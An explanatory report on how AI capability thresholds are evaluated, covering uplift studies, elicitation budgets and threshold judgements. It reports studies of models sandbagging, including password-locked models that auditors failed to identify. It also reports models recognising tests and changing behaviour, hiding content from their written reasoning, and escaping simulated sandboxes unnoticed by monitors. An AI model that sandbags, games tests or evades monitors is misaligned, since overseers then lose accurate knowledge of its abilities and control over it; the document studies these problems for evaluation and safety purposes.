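Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows that researchers can maintain a combined score as old benchmarks are replaced by new ones, but the score is imprecise. In an Epoch AI table, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 140.45 and Kimi K2 scores 140.36, with uncertainty ranges that are about six points wide and almost completely overlap. A legal threshold of 140.4 would therefore cover Claude Haiku 4.5 and exempt Kimi K2 without good evidence that the first is more capable.

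### Leaked questions and gamed scores

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the tests to be public so that providers can assess their own models cheaply. As a rule of thumb, they say a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days to set up. A score below about 65% on MMLU-Pro would rule out weak models without the full set of tests.

Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes public benchmark questions and their answers. A model may then give a memorized answer that it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. It makes models look more capable than they are, so it could put a few under the strict rules unnecessarily. The effect is worse if the reference model was trained on the questions, because its inflated score would raise the threshold, and an equally capable model that was not trained on them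 would escape the rules.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest keeping some test questions private. If a model gets 90% on the public questions and 70% on equally difficult hidden ones, it has probably memorised some answers. Providers must not see the hidden questions, so the regulator would have to run that part of the test. The experts would also forbid providers to train on the test questions, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch those that did.

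Providers that want to avoid the strict rules have the opposite incentive, to make a model look weak. (A model may also underperform of its own accord, which is a separate problem.) An accident in the experts' table shows how easily this could happen. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored −2.66, the third-worst result of 33, because it repeatedly used up its token allowance before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their test was broken. A provider could produce the same result on purpose by setting a limit that looks like a technical detail.

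They reply that detailed instructions would leave less room for tricks on the question-and-answer tests, although they concede that tests of agents would be easier to manipulate. If the regulator used the same method and got a much better result than the provider, the regulator's result would count. They also think providers would be reluctant to publish low scores, because customers would conclude that the model was bad.

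The last reply is the weakest, because a company could report a poor result to the regulator and advertise better ones from different tests, or from the same tests with more computing time. If it kept the model for internal use, it would have no customers to worry about. The regulator's power to rerun the tests is a stronger protection, provided it has the staff and gets the same version of the model that the company uses.

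### General ability and danger

Even an honest, up-to-date score would not show whether a model is dangerous. None of the four tests in the worked example measures whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen or attack a power grid. The tests fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fairly well, because that definition only compares models with one another, but they would be a poor basis for a rule about weapons.

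A weighted sum can also hide an uneven profile. A model that failed every programming task but got full marks on the other three tests would score 2.92, well above GPT-4o's score. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, considers several ways of combining results to decide whether a model is general-purpose. One is the geometric mean, which falls to zero if any single result is zero. This would be reasonable for measuring breadth but a mistake for measuring danger, because a model that is excellent at biology and hopeless at everything else could still help someone start an epidemic.

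In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), Vanschoren, who also worked on the benchmark formula, argues that a model behind the frontier can still help with cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, and that a highly capable model is not necessarily high-risk. He therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that combines general capability with safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour.

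To limit the cost, every model would first take cheap tests of general ability, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that did well enough, or that were meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take detailed tests for weapons, cyberattacks and other specific risks. This would make the decision much more relevant to harm, but a specialised model with poor general scores could still miss the detailed tests, and the quick checks would not cover knowledge of pathogens.

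The proposal is also unclear about how the two triggers combine. If a model had to meet both, a very capable model that behaved well in the safety tests would escape the strict rules. If either were enough, the rules would cover smaller models with dangerous skills, but also models that failed the tests only because they were rude or easy to trick. Vanschoren says classification rests on "a combination" of the two and leaves the cut-off to a group of experts.

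He acknowledges that tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One manipulation test measures whether a model can persuade another model to hand over money, which is quite different from manipulating a large population. A survey he cites covers 144 safety evaluations, many of them very narrow.

Many safety benchmarks also measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. AILuminate measures how well models resist prompts designed to produce dangerous or illegal answers, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. These results help evaluators decide whether a product is safe to sell. But a model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still be able to, and a thief who stole its weights could train it to stop refusing. To find out whether Heron could help a determined novice culture a pathogen, evaluators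 would have to remove its refusals and test it on that task.

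## How do evaluators decide whether a model has crossed a threshold?

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement, because people must choose which steps toward harm to test, how high a score is worrying and what to conclude when the results are mixed. For hacking, evaluators can sometimes settle the question if the model breaks into a well-protected computer in a laboratory. Nobody can run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so deciding whether a model has crossed that threshold takes much more judgement.

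### From threat model to test

OpenAI has published much of its biological evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. The evaluation is based on threat models, which describe who might do harm and how. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the High level concerns a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and the Critical level an expert pursuing a new one. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.6 as High in biology, so the main question was whether Astra had reached Critical.

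OpenAI then had to work out where an expert attacker would most need help. It invited 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop, which helped it define five bottlenecks: thinking of an idea, designing the organism, doing the laboratory work, running the operation, and automating the lab. Evaluators have to use judgement instead of measurement here because there have been very few biological attacks to learn from. Nuclear engineers also break a disaster into steps, but Jackson and colleagues point out that these engineers can specify clearly how a reactor might fail. A general-purpose model, by contrast, might help an attacker in a way that nobody at the workshop thought of.

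Each bottleneck needs a safe test. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, and a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI set a limit of 9.40 after looking at how well a simpler method did, discussing it internally and surveying 14 outside experts. Astra scored 13.13, and a version that doesn't refuse requests scored 12.58, so neither reached the limit. No one has observed danger beginning at 9.40, and OpenAI calls the limit preliminary and says it was difficult to set.

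Even a carefully designed test can measure the wrong thing. OpenAI retired two older tests when it evaluated Astra. In the first, the model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, and the limit was 30%. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. OpenAI had not told the model that each set contained exactly one correct protein, but some earlier versions of Astra inferred this from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". Guessing with this information yields a score of about 20%, two-thirds of the limit, and requires no knowledge of biology.

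In the second retired test, the model designed DNA sequences and other AI models scored them. OpenAI worried that a high score might eventually show only that its model had learned to copy the scoring models' mistakes.

Some of the newer tests avoid these problems but have others. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra estimated whether unpublished experiments would support various hypotheses. The model could not have memorised the results, but there were only 21 of them. In another test, it ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work, which included changing the DNA of harmless organisms and recovering from its own mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on that test would be concerning. If it chooses a limit after seeing the scores, it will be hard to show that the scores did not influence the choice.

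### Bringing out the model's full ability

To bring out everything a model can do, evaluators remove its refusals, give it tools and let it work for a long time, a process they call elicitation. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, covers several versions of that model, including one with no biological safeguards.

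Evaluators also have to decide how long to run a test and what resources to give the model. When OpenAI tested Astra's hacking, it gave the model web access and up to 64 additional AI agents to work on parts of the task. Astra's first working attack on a browser took 29 hours, so evaluators would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. The right stopping point depends on how much time and money a real attacker would spend, which evaluators also have to guess.

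Evaluators need a point of comparison to interpret a model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. This is strong evidence that the model knows things a novice would have to learn, but much weaker evidence that a novice could use its advice, because growing a virus also takes manual skill.

SecureBio also gives models practical tasks on a computer. One task was to reproduce published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 78% and 107% of the original tools' performance. Another test measures whether a model can get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability between the two models.

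### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It comes closest to measuring what many biological thresholds describe, which is the help a model gives to a certain kind of person.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet. The tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about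 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial found no clear evidence that the models helped, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled the success rate. When only about 6% of people finish, a trial of this size would probably miss an effect that large.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) reported a very different result after testing novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, the novices with AI also beat the experts.

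The most likely explanation for the difference is that models help much more with knowledge and planning than with practical work. If so, the danger depends on whether most attackers are held back by knowledge and planning or by practical work, and the two studies can't show which. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. A laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, so companies may have replaced the models it tested by the time the results are ready.

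The hypothetical Heron experiment, with success rates of 30% and 18%, would face the same statistical problem. If each group had 50 people, the 95% range for the ratio of 1.7 would run from about 0.8 to 3.4. With 500 people in each group, it would still run from about 1.3 to 2.1, so even 1,000 participants would not quite be enough to establish that Heron was below the company's tier of 2.

Experts are even harder to study because they are few and busy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a description of an exercise that Anthropic ran for CB-2, its higher weapons threshold, which concerns new weapons. In each of two scenarios, 16 participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding task with Claude Mythos 5.2. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths.

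Afterwards, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, or about 120 hours, which suggests that Mythos made the participants roughly seven times faster. Their estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days. But none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos often overestimated how original its ideas were. These results rely on participants' opinions and graders' estimates, so they are much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would provide.

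### The final judgement

Nobody has a formula for combining these results. OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High rather than Critical in biology. The evidence included an exercise in which two leading pandemic researchers tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards. They concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative. Some other results suggested greater capability. When SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra, one of the model's answers was the first to earn full marks for evading DNA screening, although expert reviewers were not sure it would work in practice.

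Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's decisions on borderline models as "ultimately a function of vibes". By his account, the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a little, and someone decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. He thinks this mostly produces good decisions, and he agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. But he wants to know what numbers would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise.

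He is right to ask, because if Anthropic had said in advance that an average feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing CB-2, outsiders could check its decision against the results. Without such a number, a company under commercial pressure can always find a reason to say the latest score is not quite high enough. But a single score can mislead badly, as the retired protein test shows, so a company could publish the number and explain any decision to depart from it.

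Mowshowitz also worries that no single comparison will look alarming, because each new model is only a little better than the last. He doubts that this method would reveal a dangerous model in advance.

### Why one success counts for more than many failures

Evaluators need much more evidence to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability (a rule-out claim) than to claim that it has one. Success in a fair test shows that the model has the capability, but failure may only mean that the evaluators used the wrong prompt, too few tools or too little time, or even that the model failed on purpose.

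A successful attack can be persuasive evidence of a model's capability, as in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation of Astra. The company had the model attack a widely used browser and a well-protected operating system. Its experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra found several unknown flaws in the browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours.

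Astra could not have memorised these flaws, because nobody had known about them. Its perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in browser software, is weaker evidence. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it had memorised.

Even when a model's attack succeeds, evaluators must judge whether it meets the threshold. One of the two ways to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is not obvious that one browser and one operating system count as "many". Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.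 OpenAI still concluded that Astra was Critical, which seems reasonable because OpenAI's own demonstrations were so strong.

Failures are easier to put into numbers. Suppose evaluators give a model 50 independent attempts at a task and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is p, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

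(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

A model that fails all 50 attempts at a task during testing might still succeed about once in 17 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who also made 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Dividing three by the number of test attempts gives a quick estimate of the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate, which here is 6%.

Evaluators would need 299 straight failures to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, and almost 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. That many attempts is feasible when each one is a computer program that runs overnight, but not when each one requires a person to work in a laboratory for several weeks.

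The attempts also have to be independent, and often they are not. Suppose the 50 attempts were ten tries at each of five tasks, and the model either can or can't do a given task. The evaluators would then have only five independent results, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can do would be 45%.

Both bounds apply only to the kinds of task and the methods that the evaluators tried. No calculation can show how the model would perform with a better prompt or a tool released later.

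The claim that a model has not crossed a threshold is stronger if the model fails at a task much easier than a real attack, such as answering basic questions about growing a virus. Developers could often make this argument a few years ago, but it no longer works for models that answer such questions better than experts do.

Evaluators can also look for a step that an attacker could not do alone and the model can't help with. In Anthropic's exercise, Mythos 5.2 was good at searching the literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new, which is some evidence of such a step. The argument fails if the attacker can supply that judgement, and the people CB-2 concerns would have the money to hire experts who have it.

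### Acting without proof

Because ruling out a capability is hard, developers sometimes apply stricter safeguards without knowing whether a model has it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under safeguards it called ASL-3. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists the biological tests that had left the question open, including trials in which people tried to plan how to acquire a weapon, virology questions, and attempts to evade DNA screening.

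In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, while admitting that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same with the reasoning model in GPT-5 the next month.

The argument for these decisions is that leaving out necessary safeguards is much worse than adding unnecessary ones. If the safeguards were unnecessary, some biologists were wrongly refused help and the company wasted money. If the company had left out safeguards that were needed, a novice might have had expert help building a weapon. Acting early also let both companies release their models without waiting for a long uplift study.

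Astra's cybersecurity classification went through both stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of results. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it found that Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that finding, it would have used a model with Critical capabilities for more than three weeks without the extra protections.

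When developers are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, they do not always choose the more cautious option. In 2025, Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4 were enough for it to apply the stricter safeguards. In 2026, it decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 and so did not require the next set of safeguards. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

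There is a reasonable defence of placing Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model already had safeguards for CB-1, the lower weapons threshold, so a wrong classification was less dangerous than releasing it with no protection. And if a company assumed its models had every capability it could not rule out, it would soon have to place all its best models at the highest level. But the wording of a threshold doesn't settle how certain evaluators must be, and a company that hasn't decided this beforehand can choose whichever standard suits it.

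In November, Anthropic again placed its newest model below CB-2. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A wrong decision about CB-2 would therefore matter most if an approved user turned out to be malicious or someone got past Fable's safeguards.

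OpenAI's latest classifications are higher. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as placing both GPT-6.2 models at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. OpenAI also placed GPT-6.2 Astra, but not the smaller Sol, at High for AI self-improvement, a level none of its publicly released models had reached before. Mowshowitz doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology but says he is not confident.

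### When models pass every test

A test can help show that a model is below a threshold only while models still fail it. OpenAI has retired both tests it used to decide whether a model was High in cybersecurity, because its models had become too good at them. It now treats its leading models as High or above and uses new tests to look for Critical capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biological evaluations for High and Critical.

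New tests can also become too easy quickly. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a test in which models work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The designers wrote 19 programs privately so that no model could have seen them in training. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of the challenges when it had four tries at each, and Astra solved 99.2%, so the test is already almost saturated.

Evaluators can keep testing a model's hacking ability on real software, as OpenAI did, because it always contains more flaws to find. In biology, they increasingly depend on exercises with human experts, which are slow and small in scale.

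OpenAI has no level above Critical, so a model that reaches it has no further threshold to cross. OpenAI described the GPT-6.2 models as its most capable yet for cybersecurity, but they are in the same category as GPT-6 Astra, so the improvement did not automatically trigger any new duty. The only real check is then OpenAI's decision, which it still has to make for each model, about whether its safeguards are good enough.

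Developers may also rewrite a threshold as models approach it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be reasonable, since people understand a danger better once models get close to it, but they make it harder to compare decisions about different models.

### Biology, hacking and AI research

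How well evaluators can measure a capability depends mostly on how much of the real activity they can safely reproduce.

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can test | Knowledge, computer-based design, harmless laboratory work | Complete attacks on real software in isolation | Individual research tasks |
| What they have to infer | Whether someone could carry out a whole attack | The effect on live systems with active defenders | How much faster research goes because of AI |

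Cyber offence is the easiest of the three to measure. A computer can check whether an attack worked, evaluators can repeat it hundreds of times, and they can often test it on the same software that criminals would attack. The consequences remain uncertain, because an attack that works on an isolated copy of a power company's software might fail if the company's staff noticed it and responded.

Evaluators can measure a model's biological knowledge well, but they measure its practical help rather poorly. The best evidence on practical help comes from a trial in which nine people finished the core tasks. The "High" threshold is much easier to assess than it sounds when a company acts on precaution. The "Critical" threshold is very difficult to assess because a test would have to show whether a model could help an expert create something that does not yet exist.

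OpenAI tests a model's ability to do AI research partly by asking it to fix 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra solved 78%, which was below OpenAI's threshold for High capability. Because there are so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 63% to 88%. In another test, the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. OpenAI says Astra's results on this test do not show that it could design and carry out a full-scale training run.

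Thresholds that concern the pace of a whole company's research are harder to assess. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5, it considered whether the model was close to substituting for its research staff and whether AI had dramatically accelerated progress. Measuring the acceleration properly would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and there is no otherwise identical company working without AI to compare it with.

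METR has estimated that AI makes research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz cites this estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Even if both sides accepted the estimate, they could disagree about whether it shows that research has accelerated "dramatically".

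## What can make a model look less capable than it is?

An evaluation can underestimate a model for three main reasons: weak elicitation (the testers don't draw out everything the model can do), sandbagging (the model does badly on purpose) and test awareness (the model recognises the test and behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use). Weak elicitation is the best documented and already distorts results by large amounts. Researchers have mostly seen sandbagging in models they instructed or trained to do it, but testers were bad at catching even those.

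### Computing time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has studied how hacking scores depend on the number of tokens a model may use. It measures ability as a time horizon, where a model with an 80% time horizon of two hours has an 80% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend line for leading models puts the horizon at about two hours when each attempt can use 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when it can use 50 million.

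Suppose a safety framework required stronger safeguards once a model could complete eight-hour hacking tasks. A model on that trend line would be far below the threshold with the smaller budget and far above it with the larger one.

AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most like a real attack. In one AISI exercise, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. In a study of two simulated attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which required no particular technical skill from the operator, improved results by up to 59%.

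Small token budgets also hide progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a regulator used the same small budget every year, models would seem to approach a threshold more slowly than they did.

The effect varies a lot between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much more than the usual budget on five benchmarks:

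| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
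| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, scores barely moved even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't fit that explanation very well, since the models had no tools and still improved. Evaluators therefore have to try a larger budget to find out whether the current one is large enough.

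A model that runs out of tokens on a task might have failed even with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed in one benchmark, but much larger budgets hardly raised its success rate.

AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how the score changes. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI is also trying to predict results at large budgets from results at smaller ones, which would help evaluators who can't test at the largest budgets, but whether this works is still an open question. A safety margin could cover the gap only if it were very large. For example, adding 50% to a horizon of two hours gives three hours, which is far less than 14 hours.

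Test results also go out of date after release, because falling prices let attackers afford more tokens. If the price of a token halved every year, then in a little over four years 50 million tokens would cost what 2.5 million cost now. If the price fell tenfold every year, it would take about 16 months. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can test it again and add safeguards, but it can't add them to copies people have already downloaded.

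### Tools, training and faulty software

A model's score also depends on whether it can find out that it has made a mistake. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra attempts added 9.3 percentage points when the models got no feedback, and 25.2 when the software showed them whether each answer was right. A hacker gets this feedback immediately, while someone growing a virus may have to wait weeks for it. Tools matter partly because a model that can run its own code can see whether the code works.

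Faults in the test software can hide nearly all of a model's ability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. The software limited answers to five tokens, below the hosting company's minimum, so every request failed. The few marks came from stray letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the problem, but an official who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was harmless.

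Evaluators can also use further training to bring out more ability. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, in 2025, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the further-trained model was still less capable than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High level in both fields. This finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

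But the experiment shows only what OpenAI's training methods could achieve at the time, and the company can't take the model back if someone finds better methods.

### Sandbagging

CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that by December 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. That is only partly reassuring, because a model that sandbagged well would leave little evidence. A developer could also train a model to sandbag in order to fool a regulator, or cause sandbagging by accident in a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge.

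In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators would notice sandbagging. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3, an open model, and a second team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two were, doing worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these models still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the first team could give models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the second team.

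The testers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have done better on average. The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

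Retraining was much better at recovering hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. After training on one correct answer to a question from the test, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. But some models that had not been sandbagging also improved, so improvement was not proof of sandbagging.

This confusion matters less for capability thresholds than it might seem. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen can use the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging.

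The method needs a correct answer to train on, and training on other kinds of task did not recover the hidden ability. The highest biological thresholds concern designing weapons that do not yet exist, a task for which nobody has a correct answer. Models that sandbagged for reasons of their own might also be harder to fix than models that researchers had locked with a password. Outside evaluators can retrain a model only if its developer gives them the necessary access.

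The testers had mixed results with probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal calculations. The probes correctly indicated that one model was sandbagging on many tests, but harmless habits such as double negatives caused false alarms. Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models, including five from a practice round, so they could not estimate an error rate for any of these methods.

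### Recognising a test

Current models are quite good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and coding sessions. The chance that a model rated a test as more test-like than a real transcript ranged from 76% to 89% across the models, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

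Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show whether models can recognise a test, but not how often they think about it unprompted. To measure how often they do, evaluators usually read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

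A model that recognises it is being tested may not change its behaviour as a result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how OpenAI's evaluations compare with real use. In these evaluations, an AI agent meets a warning or restriction during a long task and has to respond properly. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing changed their results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

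peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from a single added sentence. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that tempted it to take a shortcut. When the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, so it is tentative. But it may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's results, because the sentence hinted at what the test was for.

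These experiments measured behaviour, but most capability thresholds concern ability. A model that cheats less when it knows about a test has not become worse at programming. Test awareness could still lower a capability score by leading a model to deliberately underperform, though none of these experiments shows this. Test awareness is a more serious problem for loss of control, where the EU's Code allows tiers to reflect a model's tendencies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

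One countermeasure is to make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes testing how a new model responds to real conversations people had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. This is useful for common kinds of misbehaviour, but it can't replace a dangerous-capability evaluation because very few customers ask for help engineering a virus.

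Researchers who can alter a model's internal activity may be able to suppress its awareness of a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which this made a model behave during a test as it did with real users, although the researchers had first trained that model to behave differently in tests. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing test awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, which suggests that the original tests had made the models look safer than they were.

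Outsiders who can only send a model questions can't use this method. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedded evaluations, which the EU's AI Office is already considering. Apollo tests models for deception and is trying to become an embedded evaluator. It also objects to testing only the final version of a model, because by then the company may have been using earlier versions internally for months.

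### Less visible reasoning

A model's written reasoning has been one of the easiest places to spot sandbagging and test awareness, but it is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, describes AISI's tests of how easily monitors can catch a model doing something undesirable. In these tests, many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

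Without writing out any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved some mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. AISI did not measure how often they do this in ordinary use.

This makes it harder to interpret a model that rarely mentions being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less aware of the tests or just written about them less.

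Whether deliberate underperformance leaves a trace probably depends on the type of test. A model needs very little reasoning to deliberately choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, so it might do so without leaving a trace. Faking a convincing failure over 20 hours of hacking would probably take much more reasoning. AISI found that models still struggled to keep something out of their reasoning when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. METR found no evidence that Astra had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

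Evaluators can monitor what a model does as well as what it writes, but this has become less reliable too. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the many runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

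### When tests exaggerate the danger

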